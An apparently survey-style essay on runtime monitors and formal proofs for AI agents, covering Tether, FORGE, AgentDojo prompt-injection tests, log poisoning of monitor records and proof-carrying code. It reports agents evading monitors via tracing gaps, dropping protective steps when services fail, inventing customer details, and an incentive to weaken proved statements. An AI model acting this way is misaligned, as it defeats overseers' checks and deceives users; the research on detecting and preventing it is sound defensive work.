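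An approval may no longer apply by the time the agent acts. The agent may edit a draft after the director approves it, or the director may withdraw the approval before the mail goes out. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company, propose tying each permission to the exact final action, checking the conditions again at the moment of use, and letting the agent use the permission only once. They built a small prototype for money transfers and had 32 processes try to use the same permission at once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one transfer went through.

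### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor limited to watching a run and stopping it when necessary can enforce only safety properties.

The reasoning is short. At any moment the monitor has seen only the beginning of the run, so its behaviour amounts to a set *B* of beginnings that it lets pass. The runs that get through are

$$P=\{\sigma:\ \sigma_{\le n}\in B \text{ for every } n\}$$

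If a run σ is not in *P*, then some beginning of σ is not in *B*. The monitor stops every run with that beginning, so *P* is a safety property.

The result doesn't guarantee that a monitor can enforce every safety property. A monitor has to check each action before it happens, using only what it can observe. "Never enter a harmful state" is a safety property, but a monitor would need the missing world model and definition of harm to enforce it.

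Some requirements also concern several runs at once. If the Monday mail to the accountant stops only because salaries have risen, its absence leaks information about salaries, but the violation appears only when different weeks are compared. A monitor that judges one run at a time can't prevent this leak without also blocking harmless behavior, for example by banning the Monday mails altogether. A monitor that can also act, such as by sending an overdue report itself, could enforce some requirements that a monitor limited to watching and stopping the system can't.

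Schneider's monitor ends the run when an action would violate the policy, whereas monitors for AI agents usually block only that action and let the run continue. The actions that take effect still obey the policy. Continuing gives the agent a chance to find a permitted way to finish, but also more chances to find a gap in the policy.

### The same upload, allowed once and refused once

FORGE works best when each tool has a known function. But a coding agent runs commands on a computer, and a single command can start a script whose effects are hard to predict from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for such agents, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. The monitor runs each command provisionally, observes what it does, and then either applies the effects or discards them.

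The command can read the computer's ordinary files, but any changes go into a temporary layer. A tracer records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or contact another computer. A proxy holds outgoing network requests. Tether translates all this into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload, and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

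In Sistla and colleagues' example, an agent can access a company inventory labeled Sensitive and a status report labeled Public. The policy lets the agent upload only Public files to an outside website. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and then uploads the report again.

| Step | What the command does | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
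| 1 | Uploads the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Uploads the report | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check based only on the command would treat them the same way. Tether can distinguish them because the copy in step 2 changed the report's label. Passing the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, since each copy takes on the label of its source.

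Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context. When the agent reads a sensitive file, that label rises, and anything the agent writes afterward carries it. A command that copies one file to another doesn't show the contents to the language model, so the context label doesn't change. This slows the spread of labels, a problem that makes many information-flow policies unusable. Some of Tether's tracking is still approximate. If a script reads file A and then writes file B, Tether treats data as having flowed from A to B, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

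### How well Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering on running services. In the adversarial runs, an agent pursued a harmful side task alongside its ordinary work. For comparison, they also tested Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second language model reviews proposed commands. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

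| Monitor | Attacks blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | False alarms | Attacks blocked, LinuxArena | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% of 218 | 145 of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode, default | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Tether was clearly better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, the language model with the policy missed two attacks but raised a third as many false alarms, a tradeoff some companies might prefer.

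Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from editing protected files when the task had not called for it, and 7 from contacting websites the task had not declared. Sistla and colleagues think these refusals were right. The other 17 came from commands such as broad text searches, which open every file in their path, including secret ones. Tether then treats the agent as having seen the secrets and blocks many of the agent's later actions.

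An overall false alarm rate of 4.7% is low for a test but could be tiring in practice. If one run in 10,000 were hostile, Tether would raise about 465 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

The perfect score on attacks covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, where the tracer could capture it, and was of a kind that Tether models. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about the movement of data, such as a harmful change to a file the agent is supposed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require a person or model to judge the content. A stricter policy can forbid background processes and databases, but plenty of ordinary software work needs them.

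A language model drafted the policy, and the researchers repeatedly revised it against runs from the same benchmarks they used to test it, until it stopped blocking too much harmless work. The results therefore show that one set of rules can separate good runs from bad ones on these tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how well a company's first policy for its own systems would work. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

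Replayed agents can't react to a refusal, so the researchers also ran a live test with ten tasks. They told an agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around the monitor while staying within the actions that Tether models. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version. Its successes exposed gaps in the tracing, which the researchers then closed. The improvement is encouraging, but Tether didn't have complete mediation at the start, and the researchers found this out only by having an agent attack it.

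Verifiability is the hardest of the three requirements for Tether to meet. The researchers proved properties of the policy in the proof language Lean, but the trusted base is far too large for anyone to check by reading it, because it also includes the operating system's kernel, the tracer, the temporary file layer, the proxy and the code that translates system calls into actions.

### What stricter rules cost on AgentDojo

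Palumbo and colleagues let the agent react to refusals, so their results also reflect how refusals affected its work. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They tested each setup in five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In all the setups below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence that comes with the benchmark.

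| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Filter on available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict label policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. This rules out most office work, because other people's emails are untrusted text. The provenance policy permits or blocks an action based on whether the user requested it and where its details, such as the payee's account number, came from. It stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent complete nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. Even so, it prevented the agent from completing a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The tool filter, in which a language model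 chooses the permitted tools for each request, prevented far fewer tasks but let through more than three times as many attacks.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful calls. Excluding the attacks that FORGE blocked lowers the attack success rate under the provenance policy from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this setup.

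FORGE reduced performance less on a narrower task. In the drug-safety system, agents need approval before they query official label data. They made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way. With FORGE, the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59, mostly because agents were refused, asked for approval and tried again.

### Rules that need a better record

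A monitor can apply rules about approvals and sources only if its record includes that information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checked the logs of three agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC runs and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks included real timestamps, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent". The researchers had to write their own logs to show that their monitor could apply such a rule.

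They also replayed the recorded runs against five general rules, such as "no irreversible action without earlier approval". The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. The logs contain almost no approvals, so the rule about irreversible actions is triggered whenever the agent does something irreversible, and a list of risky verbs would have worked about as well.

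Even with better logging, AgentDojo's records would contain no approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve a proposed action. Kekatos and colleagues compared it with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose rules require agents to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gave permission before the change. The shortage of approvals in the attack benchmarks therefore comes from their design, which could be changed.

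Where the logs did contain useful context, more specific rules helped. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, a rule against all unapproved transfers flagged 44% of harmless runs and 79.2% of successful attacks. Limiting the rule to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data reduced these figures to 24% and 70%.

But an attacker who can plant text in what the agent reads may also be able to plant it in the monitor's record. In a simulated attack, one false entry made the attacker's account look like a known payee in 94% of the banking runs the rule had flagged. The researchers then counted a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent itself had made. This stopped the attack completely without reducing detection or adding false alarms. The two versions of the rule perform identically on clean logs, so a company that tested only on ordinary traffic could not tell that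 one was unsafe.

Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve things about each event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, its object, its recipient, the source of the data, the approval, the session, the state before, the state after, and the trust level the system assigns to the origin. The software that runs the agent already has this information when it makes a tool call, so recording it adds little overhead.

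### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the most discouraging evidence on usefulness. The verifier it tested blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

The experiment used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with 2,970 runs in total. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with different instructions, not a formal monitor, and it could make mistakes. After three refusals in a row, the software let the last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 runs and barely affected the results. The extra planning and checking multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, which is the "tax" in the title.

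The original data don't show that blocking actions reduced the share of tasks the agents completed safely (SSR), although Dantas and colleagues list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely with no verifier, and between 0% and 4.7% with a verifier that knew the rules. Total completions, safe or not, also changed little. The agents could hardly do the job within the rules even without a verifier, and blocking their actions didn't teach them how to do it.

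Many of the violations involved invented information. For example, when a customer declined to identify themselves, one agent made up a name and postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them. Almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the retail tasks were of this kind. The 94% figure for the same model and tasks is hard to interpret because the paper describes it as a share of runs in one place and a share of forbidden proposals in another.

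Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the finding and gave it their lowest certainty rating. They cite a separate benchmark in which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting all the safety constraints, but that test involved no blocking.

Later experiments with exact checks suggest the opposite. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short programs to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Each program checked a proposed change against the booking database and one rule, such as which tickets a customer may cancel. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test.

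Blocking helped because the booking system would otherwise carry out a forbidden cancellation without any error message, leaving the database wrong and the task failed. After a refusal, the agent could still complete the task. The extra checks added little where the tools already rejected forbidden changes, as in the retail tasks. Of the four checks, the one for cancellations was right all 161 times it fired, while another was right only 5% of the time. If a check crashed, the software allowed the action, whereas Mondl and colleagues chose the opposite for their policy engine.

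Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-bench, with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. *Soteria* (2026), which combines planning with a run-time monitor, completed 50.8% of the airline tasks over five rounds and recorded no violations.

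None of these replicates Sah and colleagues' experiment. The models are mostly stronger, the checks are exact, and the scoring differs, so it isn't clear which change matters most. The results do show that blocking actions doesn't always lead to a low rate of safe completion.

### Why blocking steps need not make a task safe

A monitor guarantees that each action it releases obeys the policy. The whole task ends well only if the policy permits some way to reach the goal, the agent finds it, and the policy covers the harms that matter.

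Suppose the report-writing agent deletes last week's report to make room for a new one, and the monitor then blocks the new one because it contains salaries. Allowing the deletion and blocking the new report both follow the rules, but the company ends up with no report. A monitor that checks one action at a time can't detect this problem in advance, because the agent hasn't yet produced its later actions. Someone could add a rule that the agent must write the new report before deleting the old one, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

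Refusals can also put an agent in unfamiliar situations. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of the airline tasks in which the verifier had refused something, and the rates on retail tasks were lower. Dantas and colleagues suggest an explanation, which nobody in their survey tested. Models may have seen few refusals of this kind in training, so they make more mistakes after one, and those mistakes lead to even less familiar situations. In a standard model of imitation learning, if the error rate is ε per step, the number of mistakes over *T* steps can then grow with *T*²ε instead of *T*ε.

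A finished task does not show that the agent stayed within bounds. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks to agents in office and coding environments, judged 4,461 runs unsafe. Agents still completed the task in 97.38% of those runs, so a company that checked only for failed tasks would have missed nearly all of them.

Agents may also drop a protection when something breaks. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks with a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made some of the services fail. The agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the protective service failed, and in 9 of 247 runs when the failures were random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent completed its task, so the user would have seen nothing wrong.

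Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches the requirement to an action's effect rather than to the planned sequence of steps. A file can't be sent out without proof that its current contents were scanned, but any approved scanner can do the scan. If the agent proposes different steps, ARGUS first tries them in an isolated copy of the environment, then checks the conditions again just before the real action. In a new set of 864 runs, the researchers counted 97 violations without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it.

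Blocking alone left some tasks unfinished. When ARGUS also helped the agent find a permitted alternative, DeepSeek Flash completed 22.2 percentage points more tasks with the protections intact during service failures. The benefit varied by model. Ma and colleagues consider stopping the correct result when no safe route remains or someone has withdrawn permission.

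## Proving that a limit holds, and what the proof assumes

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on 1,934 recorded runs. A company needs a proof to show that a limit holds on other runs, and the strength of that proof depends on how well its mathematical model fits the machine.

Let *R* be the set of runs that can occur while the real trusted base is operating, whatever the AI system attempts. Let *M* be the set of runs that the model of the trusted base allows, and *P* the set of runs that comply with the specification. The case for safety is then

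$$R\subseteq M\subseteq P$$

A proof checker can confirm that *M* ⊆ *P*. If *R* ⊆ *M* is also true, no real run violates the specification. But *R* ⊆ *M* is a claim about physical equipment, and people have to support it with tests, measurements and engineering experience.

The model may include runs that could never happen, as long as it includes every run that could. Tether's approximate tracking of data between files errs on the side of including extra runs, so it causes false alarms but doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the real machine can do something outside *M*, the theorem is still true, but it doesn't cover everything the machine can do.

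### An induction for the report-writing agent

Suppose the director never approves an exception, and the company wants to prove that the report-writing agent can't send payroll data to the accountant. A monitor puts marks on files and on the agent's context according to three rules:

- When the agent reads a marked file, the monitor marks the context.
- When the agent writes a file while the context has a mark, the monitor marks the file.
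- The monitor releases mail to the accountant only if the context has no mark.

The proof uses induction on the number of tool calls. If a statement *I* is true at the start, and no tool call can make it false, then it is true after any number of calls:

$$I(s_0)\ \wedge\ \forall n\,\big(I(s_n)\Rightarrow I(s_{n+1})\big)\ \Longrightarrow\ \forall n\; I(s_n)$$

Here *s*ₙ is the situation after *n* calls. The obvious choice for *I* is "the accountant has received no payroll data", but the induction fails with it. If the context held salaries without a mark, this statement could be true now and false after the next mail. The company needs a stronger statement with two parts:

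1. Every file that contains payroll data has a mark, and so does the context if it contains any.
2. The accountant has received no payroll data.

At the start, the payroll file is the only one with payroll data, the company has marked it, the context is empty and the accountant has received nothing. Each possible call then preserves both parts:

- **read(*f*)**: If *f* contains payroll data, it has a mark by part 1, so the monitor marks the context.
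- **write(*r*)**: The text comes from the context. If the text contains payroll data, the context has a mark, so the monitor marks *r*.
- **send(*m*, *a*₁)**: Mail to the director changes no file and doesn't reach the accountant.
- **send(*m*, *a*₂)**: The monitor releases the mail only if the context has no mark. By part 1, the context then contains no payroll data, so neither does *m*.
- **A blocked call**: Nothing changes.

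The conclusion holds for runs of any length, but the checker does not verify the description of the office. If a colleague pasted salaries into an old report and nobody marked it, part 1 is false from the start. The proof's case for writing assumes that the agent's text comes only from its context. If the company had trained the language model on last year's payroll, the model might reproduce salaries it had not read in this run. If the file system gains a tool for making public links, someone has to add a case for it to the proof.

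### The monitor, the software around it and the neural network

Proofs about monitors and their policies are the furthest along. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of Tether's benchmark policy, which has 24 rules, by this kind of induction. Tether's eleven kinds of action give its proofs more cases. One property is that an agent that starts without any data labeled Secret never receives any. Another is that once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, the monitor refuses every attempt to gain administrator privileges. The general form is

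$$\forall \bar a:\ \neg\,\mathrm{bad}\big(\mathrm{exec}_{\Pi}(S_0,\bar a)\big)$$

where *ā* is any finite sequence of actions, *Π* is the policy, *S*₀ is the starting state and exec gives the state that results. A language model writes either a proof of the statement or a sequence of actions that reaches the bad state, and Lean checks the result. The policy that Lean reasons about is also the one that the monitor runs, so nobody has to show that two versions agree.

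These proofs start from abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and the researchers have not proved that Tether translates real commands into them correctly. They tested the translation by generating chains of file operations whose correct translation they knew. They carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands and compared the monitor's verdicts with the correct ones. These tests and the attack tests exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

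Engineers have also proved properties of the software beneath such a monitor. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. Its proof establishes that the C code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Later proofs establish security properties, one processor family at a time. For AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, completed the proof of correctness in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. Confidentiality means that the kernel prevents a program from learning information without authorisation. Tether runs on Linux, so its trusted base includes a much larger kernel that has no comparable proof.

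Neural networks are much harder. For small ones, researchers can prove statements such as "no change of less than *ε* in any pixel alters this image's classification":

$$\forall x':\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(x')=\mathrm{class}(x)$$

A language model has billions of parameters, and its users care about properties, such as honesty, that have no agreed formula. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro themselves call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification. Proofs currently cover the software that confines such a network, not the network itself.

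### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula developed a way for a computer to run a program from a stranger safely. In proof-carrying code, the subject of his 1998 thesis, the producer of a program supplies a proof along with it:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may write only to its own part of memory.
2. The producer writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
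3. The consumer's computer works out, from the program itself, exactly which statement must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement. The computer runs the program only if it does.

Suppose a program fills the first *n* cells of a table with 100 cells, numbered from 0. The statement in step 3 is that every *i* with 0 ≤ *i* < *n* also satisfies 0 ≤ *i* < 100, and the producer can prove it if the program has already checked that *n* ≤ 100. If someone alters the program in transit to fill one cell too many, step 3 produces a different statement, with 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n* in place of 0 ≤ *i* < *n*. The old proof doesn't prove this new statement, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the producer or the network.

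Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics. Its running time is proportional to the length of the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea by making an AI system the producer. The system may write the program and the proof, but not the checker, so people don't need to know whether it is well-intentioned. People also keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same check built into physical devices. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesiser would not make a molecule and a drone would not fly. Chips would not run uncertified programs.

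The proposal becomes much more ambitious here, because a proof that a molecule is harmless would need a world model of the human body. Necula's policy concerned memory addresses, which the consumer's computer can represent exactly.

Most of the programs that carry proofs would also be ordinary code rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro expect networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, and other tools to turn these into code that people can verify. They see no reason for this to reduce performance, because they think a network's advantage is in learning, not in running what it has learned. They concede a serious problem, though. An AI system may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can write out its own knowledge as code, and by then the dangerous system already exists. They hope that a second AI system with access to the first one's network could write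 the code earlier.

### Is proof the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach "the only path to controllable AGI". They begin with Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Even the largest computers have only a finite number of states.
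2. By the theorem, if a safety property of such a system has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

The second step depends on the world model. Let *T* be the axioms that describe the machine and its surroundings, and *φ* the safety property. The completeness theorem gives

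$$T\nvdash\varphi\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{there is a structure } \mathcal{A} \text{ with } \mathcal{A}\models T \text{ and } \mathcal{A}\not\models\varphi$$

If *φ* has no proof from *T*, then some mathematical structure fits *T* and violates *φ*. That structure need not be the real world. Suppose *T* describes the agent's mail software but leaves open whether the accountant's address forwards mail to someone else. Then "payroll data never reaches a third person" has no proof, because an address that forwards mail also fits *T*. If the real address doesn't forward mail, no attacker, however intelligent, can exploit this gap in *T*.

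The step does work for a closed machine with finite memory and a complete description. Every safety property of such a machine has either a proof or a violation, and one could in principle find out which by listing every state the machine can reach, without appealing to Gödel. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. A proof may exist but be too long for anyone to find or store, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a violation is possible.

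A proof is only as reliable as the axioms in *T*. If *T* includes the axiom that the real accountant's address doesn't forward mail, but it does, the company can prove the property and still lose the payroll.

Tegmark and Omohundro grant that a system could be safe without a proof, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a capable adversary can manufacture. This is a better argument for proof than the one from Gödel, because it doesn't require every unproved system to have a flaw. But it also counts against the model, because people accept *R* ⊆ *M* on the basis of evidence, which an adversary could also manufacture.

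### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the dependence on a world model explicit. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- **A world model** includes what people are uncertain about as well as what they know.
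- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. If that isn't possible either, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate that converges to such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power. Because harm and causation are hard to define, they also allow several world models or specifications at once, weighted by plausibility.

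Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop these components, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder.

Probabilities also make it possible to see how much the world model contributes to the risk. Suppose the verifier shows that the probability of a violation is at most *ε* if the model is right, and that the model is wrong in some relevant way with probability *δ*. Then

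$$\Pr(\text{violation})\ \le\ \varepsilon+\delta$$

With *ε* at one in a billion and *δ* at 1%, the bound is about 1%. Tightening the proof further would barely lower it, so the company should spend its effort on the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend theory-based guarantees with the example of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge designers had an advantage that AI developers lack, because they could measure how steel behaves under load, and steel doesn't change its behavior in response to their calculations. The comparison supports guarantees about well-understood machinery better than guarantees about what millions of people will do with an AI system's advice.

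### What a proof costs now

The work required to write proofs was long the most practical objection to this approach. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of program. For CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one.

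Language models suit this work because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, since the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model tries again. He expected AI to make verification much cheaper, and also more necessary because people would rather have a proof than review large amounts of AI-written code by hand.

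Within a year, a good deal of evidence supported his view. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey, with help from Anthropic's Claude, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reported that the work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines of Lean, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

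*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later and far larger effort by Anthropic and the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test already contains a rough specification, that the program shouldn't crash. Software turned the tests into formal statements by replacing "these inputs" with "every input up to 64 MB". The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

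The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, another proof language. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. By this rough measure, AI-written proofs are no more compact than the seL4 proof, but they are cheaper because people no longer have to write them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

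The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years makes the newer work look more impressive than it is, because most of the new theorems are weaker. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they cover 239 entry points and a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment. They establish that the test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, so a library could pass and still compute the wrong answer. A few results are stronger, such as a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

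A Google project comes closer to seL4 in the strength of its proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. Their proof covers the unmodified machine code and shows that the protocol authenticates the people in a conversation and protects earlier messages if someone later steals a key. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The result depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor.

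Those 26,000 lines are only 0.4% of the total, but they are three times as long as the seL4 kernel's C code. Reading specifications and models carefully is now the part that takes the most effort. This is easier in pure mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The theorem itself fits on one line, so anyone who knows some algebra can check that it is stated correctly.

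The fall in the cost of proofs almost entirely removes one obstacle to Omohundro's proposal. A policy engine, a token counter or a monitor is small compared with libsignal, so a developer that can write down what these components should do could probably get a proof that they do it.

### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

The translation errors that spoil formal policies can also spoil proofs, now that AI systems write the model and the specification too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. One tool declared *x* to be a natural number, as in

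```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

No natural number *x* satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A company could make the same mistake by relying on an assumption that no real run satisfies to prove that its agent never leaks the payroll.

Models of software can also be wrong without anyone noticing. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that keeps copies of data on several computers, it returned roughly the textbook version of the underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI systems, the software models they wrote scored nearly 100% on grammar and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

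Specifications for small, self-contained problems are more reliable. ScienceToStartup, summarising a 2026 evaluation of Claude Code, reports that the tool wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, and that a stricter automatic test accepted 81.3%. The figures differ partly because the two standards differ on what counts as the same specification, so someone still has to read the specifications that met only the looser standard.

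Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, recommend using an ordinary program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, to translate source code into its mathematical form. If someone finds an error in one rule, correcting it fixes every translation that used the rule. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes the company's pipeline for cryptographic code, in which fixed tools translate the code, an existing library supplies the mathematical targets, and AI systems only fill in the proofs. Developers can also run the mathematical version and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, which takes little effort but doesn't prove that the two match.

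Chaudhuri and colleagues likewise separate writing the specification from proving it. People guide the agent that writes specifications and approve the result, and Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the approved statement. The separation matters because an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

Buyers also need to know which parts of a product the proof covers, which they can't learn from the word "verified" alone. Symbolic Software (2026) reported six vulnerabilities in cryptography software from CE Labs, a verification firm, including two severe ones in a library that Signal uses. Its account is one side of a bitter dispute. CE Labs had asked for examples of bugs that verification should have caught, which are different from bugs in code that nobody had verified.

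### Compilers, side channels and physical machines

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler correctly translates that code into machine instructions. But a compiler may have bugs, or an attacker may have altered it to insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. Verifying the machine code itself removes this assumption, whichever compiler or language produced the program. Anthropic did this for RISC-V, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did it for AArch64. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers, which is considerably harder to describe than the other two.

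The processor is still in the trusted base. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone adds a tiny hidden component to a chip during manufacture. Each time a rare instruction runs, the component gains a little charge, until it opens a back door. The chip behaves as its description predicts until the attacker triggers the back door, and tests are unlikely to include the sequence of instructions that does so. They propose protected manufacturing and chips that are easier to inspect.

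Even a chip that nobody has tampered with may do things that the model leaves out. A side channel leaks information through a physical effect of a computation, such as its running time or power use. For example, one program can learn something about another by timing its own access to a shared cache, even if the two share no files or memory. If the model contains memory and registers but no clock, runs with this kind of leak lie outside *M*, and a proof of confidentiality doesn't cover them. The seL4 confidentiality proof has this limitation. Engineers can add time to the model or change the hardware so that programs don't share caches, but both take effort and require knowing that the channel exists.

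Exact models are mostly unavailable for anything outside the computer. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs concern symbols and can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published a response to such critiques in 2025. Dalrymple and colleagues already require less than Dickson's objection might suggest, since they accept probabilities in place of certainty and want the world model to err on the side of including too many possible effects. Tegmark and Omohundro also list bounding errors in physical models as an unsolved problem.

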